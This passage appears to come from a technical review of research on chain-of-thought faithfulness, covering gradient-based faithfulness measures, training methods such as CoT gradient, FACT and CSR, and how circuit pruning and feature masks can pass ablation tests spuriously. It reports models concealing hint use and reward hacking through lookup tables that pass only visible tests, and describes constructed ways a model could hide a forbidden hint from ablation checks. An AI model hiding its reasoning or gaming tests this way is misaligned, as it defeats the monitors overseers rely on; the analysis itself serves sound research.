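If a model settles on an answer and then writes a flawless derivation, the written reasoning is sufficient to support the answer, but the model didn't need it to get there. Another model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer but leave out a hint that influenced it, so the reasoning is necessary but incomplete.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a second language model and compute the entropy of its answer. For completeness and necessity, they use the two masked gaps described at the start, one from hiding the prompt and one from hiding the reasoning. They also use a pair of gradient measures. Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be the loss on the answer and $e_t$ the embedding of token $t$. The length of the gradient, $g_t = \lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_A / \partial e_t \rVert$, shows how strongly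 a tiny change to that token would affect the loss. The measures are shares of the total:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

DE stands for direct effect. A faithful model should have a low prompt share and a high reasoning share.

These shares still work well when the model is nearly certain. With two possible answers, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the given answer. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks every $g_t$ by a factor of fifty, but this factor cancels in the ratio.

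The prompt share also includes influence that passes from the prompt through the hidden states at the reasoning positions, which an attention mask misses. The words of the reasoning stay fixed while the gradient is computed, so any prompt influence the share measures has bypassed those words, either by direct attention or through those hidden states.

However, the two shares and the answer's own share add up to one. When the answer's share is stable, any fall in Grad-DE means an equal rise in Grad-Nec, so the two changes aren't independent evidence. The shares also depend on length. If every token had the same gradient, a 100-token prompt followed by 100 tokens of reasoning would give each a share of about 50%. Tripling the reasoning would raise its share to 75% without making any token matter more.

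### Which measure ranks two models correctly?

Jia and colleagues validated the measures with the planted-hint comparison mentioned at the start, using difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset. Four leading language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By their judgment, Qwen3-8B's reasoning did so 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, an open-weight model trained on a larger model's reasoning.

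Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the entropy measure and both gradient measures, but the masked necessity gap ranked the two models in the wrong order. Because of this reversal, and because the completeness gap varied erratically with entropy, Jia and colleagues treat the masked gaps only as secondary evidence.

This is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because there is only one pair of models to rank and a random guess would be right half the time. The significance tests cover many questions, but they show only that the models differ on each measure. The models also differ in size and training, either of which could affect a gradient share.

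The necessity gap may not have been wrong, either. It measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which is separate from whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Masking the reasoning leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly writes that it will follow the professor's suggestion might also follow it without writing anything. That model should have a small gap. The inversion counts against the measure only if models that disclose more also depend more on their reasoning, which the experiment doesn't test.

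A variant of the necessity gap uses the second model for both runs, which is convenient when the first model's weights are unavailable. But Jia and colleagues explain that this variant measures whether the second model needs the text. A second model strong enough to solve the problem alone will show a small gap even if the first model depended on every line.

### Four changes to the weight update

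The training methods all start from GRPO and differ only in how the rewards change the weights.

| Method | Change during the weight update | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt | Altered |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens attend to the prompt, but no gradient flows back along those links | Unchanged |
| CoT gradient | Only the computation at reasoning positions can change the weights | Unchanged |
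| FACT | A small adversarial change to the prompt's vectors | Altered |

None of these methods rewards a counterfactual gap. With the update mask, training raises the probability of well-rewarded answers in the masked run, so a broken masked run makes the loss worse. In the earlier notation, the weight $\alpha$ on masked training is positive and the weight $\lambda$ on the gap is zero, which removes the incentive to produce artifacts. The drawback is that the model writes its attempts with the prompt visible but learns from them with the prompt partly hidden.

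The gradient mask avoids this mismatch with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a number unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The answer can still use the prompt through attention links, but training can't directly strengthen those links.

CoT gradient restricts where learning happens. Suppose a layer multiplies the input $x_t$ at each position by a matrix $W$, and let $\delta_t$ be the gradient that reaches the layer's output there. The usual gradient for $W$ is a sum over all positions, and CoT gradient keeps only the reasoning positions:

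$$\nabla_W = \sum_{t \in C} x_t\, \delta_t^{\top}.$$

The reward for a right answer still sends a gradient back through attention to the reasoning. Computation at the answer positions no longer adds its own terms to the gradient, so the model has less opportunity to learn new ways of reading the answer from the prompt. This doesn't fully prevent such learning, because all positions share the same weight matrices. The model could also learn to store useful information in the hidden states at the reasoning positions without putting it into words.

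FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) finds the small change to the prompt's vectors that would most increase the loss, then trains the model on the changed version. Models that depend heavily on fine details of the prompt are the most vulnerable to such changes, so this training should reduce that dependence.

### Hint use and cheating became easier to see

In the first experiment, Gemma-3-1B solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention hints substantially more often, and CoT gradient also gave much higher accuracy on problems with wrong hints. The other three mostly made hint use more visible without stopping it.

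The mention rate is a crude measure because it counts any reasoning that contains the hinted number. That number is also the right answer three times in four, so a model that ignored the professor's hint and calculated the answer correctly would still be counted as mentioning it.

A second test is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far the answer distribution moved in each case. If $K_C$ is the movement after changing the reasoning and $K_P$ the movement after changing the prompt, the score is

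$$\frac{K_C - K_P}{K_C + K_P}.$$

For example, movements of 0.1 nats for the reasoning and 0.9 nats for the prompt give a score of −0.8. The score drifted downwards under ordinary GRPO. It stayed near or above zero with CoT gradient and both masks, and FACT improved it less consistently. The test replaces one number with another, so blocked attention can't explain the result. But the replacement makes the prompt and the reasoning disagree, so the test shows which copy of the number the model follows when the two conflict.

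#### Code that passes only the visible tests

In the second experiment, Gemma-3-4B received faulty programs along with the tests they had to pass. The reward depended only on those visible tests. Under every method, the model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its programs passed only about 32% of hidden tests. It had learned to write lookup tables, which return the expected output for each test input instead of computing it.

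Models trained with ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask produced these tables without showing them in the reasoning. With each of CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT, the tables appeared in the reasoning much more often. CoT gradient was the most stable of the three, and a language-model judge found that nearly all of its cheating solutions were disclosed. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern.

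The gradient mask may have failed because the model could already copy test cases from the prompt and didn't need to strengthen its attention to them. The model could still learn to write better tables through updates from the answer positions. CoT gradient also leaves the forward pass intact, but it keeps those positions from contributing to the update, which could explain why it did better.

It is less clear how much the disclosure would help a monitor. In one printed example, the FACT model writes in its reasoning that the code reads its dimensions incorrectly, introduces a "corrected version", and then writes a lookup table, which the final answer repeats. The reasoning still describes the cheating as a repair, and a monitor could have found the same table by reading the submitted program.

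This kind of drafting is a natural result of the update mask. If the answer tokens can't attend to the test cases in the prompt, the easiest way for the model to reproduce those cases is to copy them from its reasoning. The answer then does depend on the reasoning, but we learn little from this about how the model decided to cheat.

#### Hints that never appeared in training

The third experiment is more relevant to monitoring, because the final answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model followed a hint. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only ordinary GRPO and CoT gradient here, because both masks need memory that grows with the square of the text's length.

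The two models were about equally accurate without hints and equally likely to follow wrong hints. But the model trained with ordinary GRPO became less likely to disclose a hint it had followed. In the model trained with CoT gradient, explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and implicit acknowledgement, a looser measure, reached about 90%.

The looser measure may again overstate how well the method works. If it counts the hinted number wherever it appears, as in the arithmetic experiment, a model that adopts the hint and states its answer at the end of its reasoning will pass automatically. The explicit rate is more reliable evidence, and by that measure CoT gradient prevented a decline but produced little improvement. This result is still useful because the model had no opportunity to learn a habit of mentioning hints. Counterfactual Simulation Training, by contrast, teaches disclosure by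 planting hints in the training data.

### How independent are the gradient measures?

FACT is uncomfortably close to the measure that judges it. In the experiments, it changes every number in the prompt's embeddings by $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a small $\varepsilon$, the resulting loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(e + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + \varepsilon \sum_{t \in P} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_1 .$$

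The added term is the total size of the gradients at the prompt, so training on the changed prompt penalises them. Grad-DE has nearly the same quantity in its numerator, except that it uses the loss on the answer, while FACT uses the loss for the policy update. A lower Grad-DE after FACT therefore mostly confirms that the optimisation worked.

The other training methods differ more from the measure, Grad-DE. The gradient mask removes some gradients during training, but Grad-DE is computed with all gradients restored, and it correctly showed no benefit from the mask on code repair. CoT gradient restricts gradients with respect to the weights, while Grad-DE uses gradients with respect to the input embeddings. CoT gradient also did better on code repair when measured by the entropy of the second model's answer, which involves no gradients of the trained model. However, a model that has just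 read a draft of the program can naturally predict the final version easily.

The best support for CoT gradient is therefore that its gradient scores, the test with altered hints and the explicit acknowledgements on unseen hints all agree. For FACT, most of the evidence has to come from the behavioural results.

### A mask that stays on after training

*CASE* also hides the question from the answer tokens, but it keeps the mask on whenever people use the model, so the developer can see any damage from the mask in the model's ordinary accuracy.

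Some of the method's training examples contain reasoning that argues for a wrong answer and use that answer as the target. The table separates the effect of the training from the effect of the mask for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Answers that change when dots replace the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% |
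| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% |

The mask causes nearly all of the increase in the last column. When the answer tokens can't attend to the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model can do little but guess. Random guessing among four options would change 75% of answers. The model changed fewer, perhaps because the answer options remained visible or because the dots' hidden states carried information about the question.

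The accuracy column is more informative. The model scored slightly higher with the mask than without it, even though it hadn't been trained with the mask. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set, accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 84.4%. Hiding the question from the answer tokens seems to disrupt this model very little when it can still read its reasoning and the options. This is encouraging for training with the same mask, but it doesn't extend to masks that hide the reasoning.

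### Rewarding an answer for changing

Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, or CSR, leaves everything visible and changes what the reasoning says. In each training step:

1. The model reads a question $X$, then writes reasoning $T$ and an answer $Y$.
2. A small editor network changes an operator in the reasoning, for example from minus to plus, to give $T'$.
3. A checking program confirms that the original reasoning was valid and the edited version isn't. If either check fails, training uses the task loss alone.
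4. The model computes its answer distribution again after reading the edited reasoning.
5. Training widens the gap between the distributions by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid T, X) \parallel p(Y \mid T', X)\big),$$

with $\lambda$ normally set to 0.5.

Akter and colleagues measure success by Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity, the share of correctly answered questions for which such an edit changes the answer. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with CSR for Llama-2-13B.

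| Dataset | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from documents) | 25.1% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| ProofWriter (formal logic) | 19.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |

The gains are large, with little loss of accuracy. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, reached a sensitivity of only 52.3% on GSM8K. An efficient version of CSR increased training time by 8.7%.

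The gains don't seem to come from KL divergence being unbounded. When Akter and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, sensitivity on GSM8K still reached 83.7%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduced accuracy to 76.8% and sensitivity to 78.9%.

As in the earlier model with two routes, the objective can favour weakening the direct route from the question to the answer, even though this makes the model somewhat less reliable. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the direct route adds 4 to the right answer's logit in both runs, while valid reasoning adds another 2 and edited reasoning subtracts 2. Removing the direct route raises the gap from 0.11 nats to 1.52 and lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.998 to 0.88. Akter and colleagues' proof that CSR prevents shortcuts incorrectly assumes that the gap doesn't depend on the shortcut, but in this example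 removing the shortcut widens the gap, which supports their conclusion.

#### What counts as a changed answer

One published example shows how hard the sensitivity score is to interpret. Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8 on crayons. The model writes that "20 - 8 = 12 dollars" remain, and the edit changes this to "20 + 8 = 12 dollars". Given the edited reasoning, the ordinary model still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28.

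Akter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model ignored its final step. But the edited step still states a result of 12, so a model that relied only on its reasoning and copied the answer from it would also answer 12. To get 28, the CSR model had to disregard the stated result and recalculate from the altered operator. If many edits are like this, the 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning understates how much the model used its reasoning.

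The score also doesn't measure whether the new answer fits the edited reasoning. A model could score 100% without ever taking an answer from its reasoning if it worked out the answer from the question, checked the reasoning for errors, and switched to any other answer when it found one. The 28 in Jessie's case suggests that CSR taught something better, but a single example can't establish that. Counting how often the new answers match the edited reasoning would settle this.

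Akter and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic edits, then tested it on changes to comparisons, such as "greater than", and to quantifiers, such as "all". Sensitivity was 71.4% for comparisons and 64.2% for quantifiers, compared with 12.3% and 8.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on swapped names in HotpotQA carried over to altered words for time and cause, with sensitivities of 76.8% and 73.5%. The model had therefore learned more than how to respond to a plus sign. Paraphrases also changed its answers less often than before, so it hadn't become sensitive to every edit.

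The imagined error-checking model would pass all of these tests too. The new edits still introduce errors and the paraphrases don't.

Sensitivity to an edited operator may not extend to other interventions either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared CSR with GRPO using an intervention that removed a reasoning step, and found identical rewards. That run lasted only 50 training steps, so it is weak evidence against CSR, but it gives no sign that the effect carries over to deletion.

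#### The anti-gaming table

Akter and colleagues knew that a model might learn superficial rules, such as ignoring plus signs. They compared several ways of choosing the edits and rated how well each one resisted gaming.

| Training | Sensitivity on GSM8K | Sensitivity on HotpotQA | Rated resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4% | 25.1% | Not rated |
| CSR with fixed operators | 71.3% | 68.7% | Low |
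| CSR with diverse operators | 82.1% | 79.8% | Medium |
| CSR with the learned editor | 85.1% | 84.6% | High |

The ratings follow the sensitivity scores exactly, and sensitivity is very close to what CSR trains, so a model that gamed the score perfectly would receive the highest rating. The table supports the claim that varied edits produce more sensitivity than fixed ones, but it does not support the label "Genuine faithfulness" in the last row.

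The learned editor is rewarded partly for increasing the same KL divergence that the model is trained to increase, so it favors edits that change the answer most. It therefore doesn't provide an adversarial test either, since an adversary would look for serious errors that the model fails to respond to. Removing the KL reward from the editor lowered sensitivity by an average of 12.2 points.

Planted hints would have been a better check, because CSR never trains on them. If CSR makes reasoning faithful in general, a trained model should also become more likely to disclose that a hint changed its answer.

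### Obedience to the text and the cost of ignoring errors

The correct answer to Jessie's problem is 12 dollars however the working is edited, but CSR penalises a model that notices the error in an edited step and still answers 12. The earlier worry about punishing error correction therefore applies directly to CSR. A model may also change its answer because it follows whatever the written steps contain, rather than because it is reasoning.

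The ambiguity predates CSR. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several of the standard tests, including one that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. Later studies generally interpret a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. Kang and colleagues' experiment with altered digits showed that this interpretation can be misleading when the model detects the mistake.

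Other researchers use almost identical edits to measure how well models recover from errors, a skill they want models to have. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) switches operators and moves decimal points in partial solutions, then counts how often the model recovers and reaches the right answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also recommends training models to recover. These studies count it as a success when a model keeps its answer after an operator swap, while CSR counts it as a failure.

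Failing to recover can also be dangerous. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models were sometimes more easily distracted by short, irrelevant insertions. In a related test with harmful insertions, the smallest model in each of three families resisted best. Rewarding models for following edited reasoning could make them even worse at recovering.

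Defenders of CSR reasonably reply that someone monitoring a model wants its actions to follow from what it writes, even when the writing is wrong. If the model silently corrects a mistake, the monitor learns that the answer came from somewhere other than the visible text. On this view, correction is welcome as long as the model writes it down.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) provides some experimental support for distinguishing recoveries that the text acknowledges from those it doesn't. Changes that made one kind more common made the other less common, which suggests that training could discourage silent recovery without discouraging open recovery.

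CSR can't make this distinction, because it computes the answer distribution immediately after the edited reasoning. The model has no chance to write "that should be a minus" before it answers. A fairer version would let the model continue reasoning after the edit, then penalise a right answer only if the model never corrected the mistake in writing. This would be less simple than CSR, because it would need a way to recognise corrections.

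On GSM8K, CSR training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. After an edit to its reasoning, the ordinary model kept its original answer on 77.6% of correctly answered questions, and the CSR model on 14.9%. If the models recovered from their own slips at the same rates, CSR would lower accuracy by about 0.63 points for every 1% of solutions containing such a slip, so the observed loss would correspond to slips in about 1.3% of solutions. Either these slips are rare on GSM8K, or the model responds differently to its own mistakes than to the editor's. The loss could be much larger on long problems where a model often has to backtrack, and testing only on easy arithmetic would miss it.

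#### Sensitivity and stability can pull apart

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one faithfulness score improves others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, ranked them by one score, and trained three small models to prefer the highest-ranked. They used the corrupted runs only to rank the chains, so gradient descent couldn't damage those runs directly. *LIFT* (2025) replaces reasoning steps with irrelevant facts and, similarly, uses the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability only to select and weight training examples.

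One of the scores rewards an answer for changing after an inserted mistake, and another rewards it for staying the same after a paraphrase. Training on the first made the second worse in 8 of 12 comparisons, while other pairs of scores often improved together. With CSR, by contrast, stability under paraphrase improved. The studies used different models, edits and training methods, so we can't tell which of these explains the conflicting results.

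Sun and colleagues also combined the weight changes from two models, one trained on a truncation score and the other on a score that replaces the reasoning with filler. On one dataset, the average fall in the original answer's probability after truncation more than tripled, from 0.12 in the untrained Llama-3.1-8B to 0.38 in the combined model. The average shift after a paraphrase, which should be zero, also rose, though only from 0.022 to 0.040.

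## How optimisation satisfies an ablation test without the intended mechanism

When training changes a model's weights, it is hard to tell whether a better ablation score comes from a better mechanism, because both can change at once. Researchers have also optimised other things against ablation scores, such as which components of a network to keep or which parts of an input to show. When the network's weights stay frozen, its mechanism can't have improved, so these cases show how the score can improve without it.

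### Searching for a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, hoping this would produce circuits simple enough for a person to read. For each of 20 tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched the trained model for the smallest circuit that could do the task.

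The circuits consist of nodes, each a single neuron or a single channel into or out of a layer. The search, called pruning, gives each node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replaces the node's value $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the pretraining data. Every node outside the circuit is therefore mean-ablated, on every prompt and at every token. Gradient descent adjusts the $\tau_i$ to lower the task loss plus a charge for each node kept. Since a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve. The finished circuit must reach a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 0.86. Gao and colleagues also tune the settings of the search, with 256 pruning runs for each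 pairing of model and task.

At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The evidence is even better for one circuit, which tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that signal, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. This test used ordinary inputs and no ablation.

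Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. When they tried giving the unwanted nodes values from other real inputs, it was much harder to get the circuits to perform well. They defend mean ablation by arguing that implausible internal states should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance, but pruning searches for the ablations that perform best. There are about 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so combinations that help by accident can be extremely rare and the search could still find them.

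### A circuit for a nonsense task

A later replication applied the method to small models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. As a control, the researcher replaced the correct answers with words that make no sense there, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this control task, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real task.

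The circuit probably uses a real signal for the name's gender, because the model needs one to choose pronouns. But turning that signal into "is" or "when" would not have helped the model predict text, so the rest of the circuit's behaviour must come from the ablation. The real task needed fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its accuracy could have concluded that the model contained a mechanism for this task.

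The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns kept this head but none of the nodes that compute its queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every position and could no longer find the name as it did in the original model. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else.

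Pruning also changed what other nodes responded to. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is, but anyone can check for it by comparing a node's values in the full and pruned runs.

The clearest failure involved prompts with two names, such as "when Leo fell over, Mia helped", where the pronoun should match the first name. The researcher pruned on prompts whose two names had different genders. A circuit can do well on these by choosing a pronoun that matches the first name or one of the opposite gender to the second, but the second rule gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender.

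On same-gender prompts, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting masks and data orders, 77 reached the target loss and so passed the ablation test. Many of these 77 circuits used a rule that predicts the opposite of what the model does on same-gender prompts, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero.

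Researchers have found related problems with other search methods. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when different circuits, sometimes with little overlap, reproduce the model's performance on the same task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated searches from 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same search method. Sometimes the ablation score favoured a circuit that behaved worse on new prompts than another the search had already found. *MechRL* (2026) uses an ablation score based on KL divergence to reward a reinforcement-learning policy that decides which connections to cut, so the choice of test prompts is especially important.

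The replication doesn't directly discredit the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because it used different models and, after an initial comparison, set unwanted nodes to zero instead of their means. The researcher chose zero ablation because it usually produced smaller circuits at the same loss, but choosing the method by circuit size added to the optimisation pressure. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

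Pruning is closest to the reversed training objective, since the goal of both is an ablated run that still gives the desired output. The nonsense task shows that such a run need not use the original computation. A trainer can change the weights, which gives it many more ways to succeed, but it usually can't choose freely among thousands of nodes to ablate. The results are less relevant to rewarding a wide gap, since it takes almost no searching to make an ablated run do badly.

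### Errors that cancel

Ablating many nodes at once can hide large changes, because the effects of removing different nodes may cancel. Suppose three parts of a model affect its choice of pronoun in the two-name task. The first adds 4 to the logit of the pronoun that matches the first name. The second adds 4 to the logit of the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, and the third, a corrector, subtracts 4 from that same logit. Each part's contribution averages zero over the dataset, so zero and mean ablation give the same results. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun.

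| Parts left in place | Names of different genders | Names of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| First-name part | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Second-name part | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Second-name part and corrector | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On prompts with names of different genders, removing the first-name part alone lowers the correct pronoun's logit by 4, and removing the corrector alone raises it by 4. Removing both leaves the output unchanged. A search limited to these prompts could select either the first-name part or the second-name part, since each gives a one-node circuit with the same loss. Such cancellation could have caused the replication's failed circuits, though the replication didn't establish that it did.

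A circuit that outperforms the full model is a warning sign. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores circuits by how much of the right word's original probability they reproduce, and explains that the score can exceed 1 when the removed neurons mainly suppress that word. The score averaged 1.01 across 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, but an average near 1 can combine circuits that lost useful neurons with others that lost suppressive ones. Ablating the circuit instead of the other neurons left a median of 12% of the original probability, but much more survived for some prompts, which indicates redundant routes.

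Testing the removed parts separately would also expose the cancellation in the example, since each has a large effect alone. Ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets extends this check to circuits with too many parts to test individually.

Training can create parts that cancel each other out, as well as find existing ones. Suppose a model chooses between two answers directly from the prompt, with log-odds of 4 in favour of the right one. Training could make it add 8 through the hidden states at the reasoning positions and subtract 8 through a direct route from the prompt. The full run still has log-odds of 4, but hiding the reasoning leaves −4. The right answer's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02, for a gap (KL divergence) of 3.86 nats, even though the answer doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

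Mean ablation detects a constant that one layer adds and another removes, but it wouldn't detect this pair, because both contributions change with the right answer. Substituting reasoning that names the wrong answer would reveal the problem, as with the earlier toy model. This is a constructed case, not a finding about a trained model. It would be harder to notice than PAPO's collapse into unrelated tokens, because the ordinary output stays the same.

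### Weak signals that normalisation restores

The final rescaling of the hidden state can hide the loss of an attention head, and it can also make a faint signal look strong after pruning. In a simple example, a state has two numbers, where the first is the evidence for the right answer and the second is everything else. The model rescales the state to length 1, then multiplies the first number by 10 to get the right answer's lead over the only alternative.

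| Run | State | After rescaling | Lead | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | 0.998 |
| Pruned, zero ablation | (0.3, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | >0.999 |
| Pruned, with the full model's scale | (0.3, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Pruned, with the background kept at its mean | (0.3, 4) | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.7 | 0.68 |

The circuit in the second row kept only a tenth of the evidence, but it is more confident than the full model because the ablation also removed everything else that took up a share of the length. If the background is the same on every input, as in the last row, mean ablation preserves it. This may partly explain why the replication found smaller circuits with zero ablation.

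The hidden state before the final rescaling was smaller in the pruned models. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full run, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach a given loss. With the scale fixed, the larger of two models generalised better to same-gender prompts, but the smaller one generalised worse. Normalisation therefore explains much of why the circuits could be so small, but not why they sometimes learned the wrong rule. The 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings, so an unlucky choice could have affected them all.

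After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale the circuit's output scores by fitting a multiplier and an offset, because the circuits are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. A multiplier of 10 would turn a lead of 0.6 into 6. For the list-nesting circuit, they also strengthened one component by hand to make up for another they had removed. They first checked that the two were redundant by replacing the one they later removed with a scaled copy of the other throughout the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set that component to zero. The check is sensible because rescaling might otherwise conceal missing computation.

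During training, normalisation can let a model use a forbidden hint without penalty under the reversed objective, which penalises changes caused by ablating the hint. Suppose the hint contributes (2.7, 3.6) to the state and permitted reasoning contributes (0.3, 0.4). Their sum, (3, 4), rescales to (0.6, 0.8). Without the hint, (0.3, 0.4) rescales to the same state, so the penalty is zero. But if the hint favoured the other answer and contributed (−2.7, 3.6), the sum would be (−2.4, 4) and the model would follow the hint. Swapping the hint, or holding the normalisation scale fixed during ablation, reveals the influence that ordinary ablation misses.

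Unlike pruning, training can arrange the model's contributions this way. The penalty only requires the permitted route to point in the same direction when the hint is absent, even if that route is too weak to resist the hint.

### Masks that carry the answer

A mask can also pass a test by encoding the answer in which features it shows. In the methods that Jethani and colleagues studied, a selector network reads the whole input and chooses a few features to show, and a predictor trained alongside it predicts the class from those features alone. If the predictor succeeds, the selected features are supposed to explain the classification, but the two networks can instead learn a code in which each choice of features stands for a class.

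The smallest example has two features, each 0 or 1, and a label that records whether they are equal. Either feature alone doesn't help predict the label, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. The selector reads both features but is allowed to show only one.

| Features | Label | Feature shown | Chance of "same", given only its value | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | second | 50% | same |
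| 1, 1 | same | second | 50% | same |
| 0, 1 | different | first | 50% | different |
| 1, 0 | different | first | 50% | different |

The predictor is always right, but it doesn't use the value it receives. It has learned that the second position means "same" and the first means "different". Changing the shown value while keeping the mask in place would reveal this, because the predictor's answer would not change.

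Jethani and colleagues proved that when the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the label. In their experiments, a method called L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. They then tested the selected pixels with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images with random masks, which can't encode the label. Its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with that predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

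#### A code that an independent evaluator can miss

Random masks prevent the predictor from learning an arbitrary code, but the choice of features can still contain information about the label that their values don't. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label even after we know their values.

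One example uses three independent coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with the same probability. An explanation limited to one feature shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. It never shows $c$, although $c$ determines whether $a$ or $b$ predicts the label.

An evaluator that sees only $a$ should give the matching label a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 when $a$ matters and 0.5 when it doesn't. But the explanation shows $a$ only when it matters, so the evaluator is right 90% of the time. The hidden use of $c$ therefore shows up as a gap between the evaluator's 70% confidence and its 90% accuracy, which measuring accuracy alone would miss.

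EVAL-X can also score an explanation by the average log-probability that the evaluator gives the correct label. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, which beats the −0.61 of a non-encoding explanation of the same size that always shows $a$. An explanation that shows $c$ and the relevant feature gets the best possible score, −0.33, but it needs two features. Puli and colleagues prove in general that an explanation with the best possible score can't be encoding. This guarantee doesn't apply when a limit on size makes that score unattainable, and explanations usually have such a limit because people want them short.

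Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(\text{selection}; \text{label} \mid \text{values}),$$

where $I$ is the extra information about the label in the choice of features. In this example it is about 0.10 nats. With $\alpha = 20$, the setting in their experiments, the score falls to about −2.48, well below the −0.69 for showing nothing useful.

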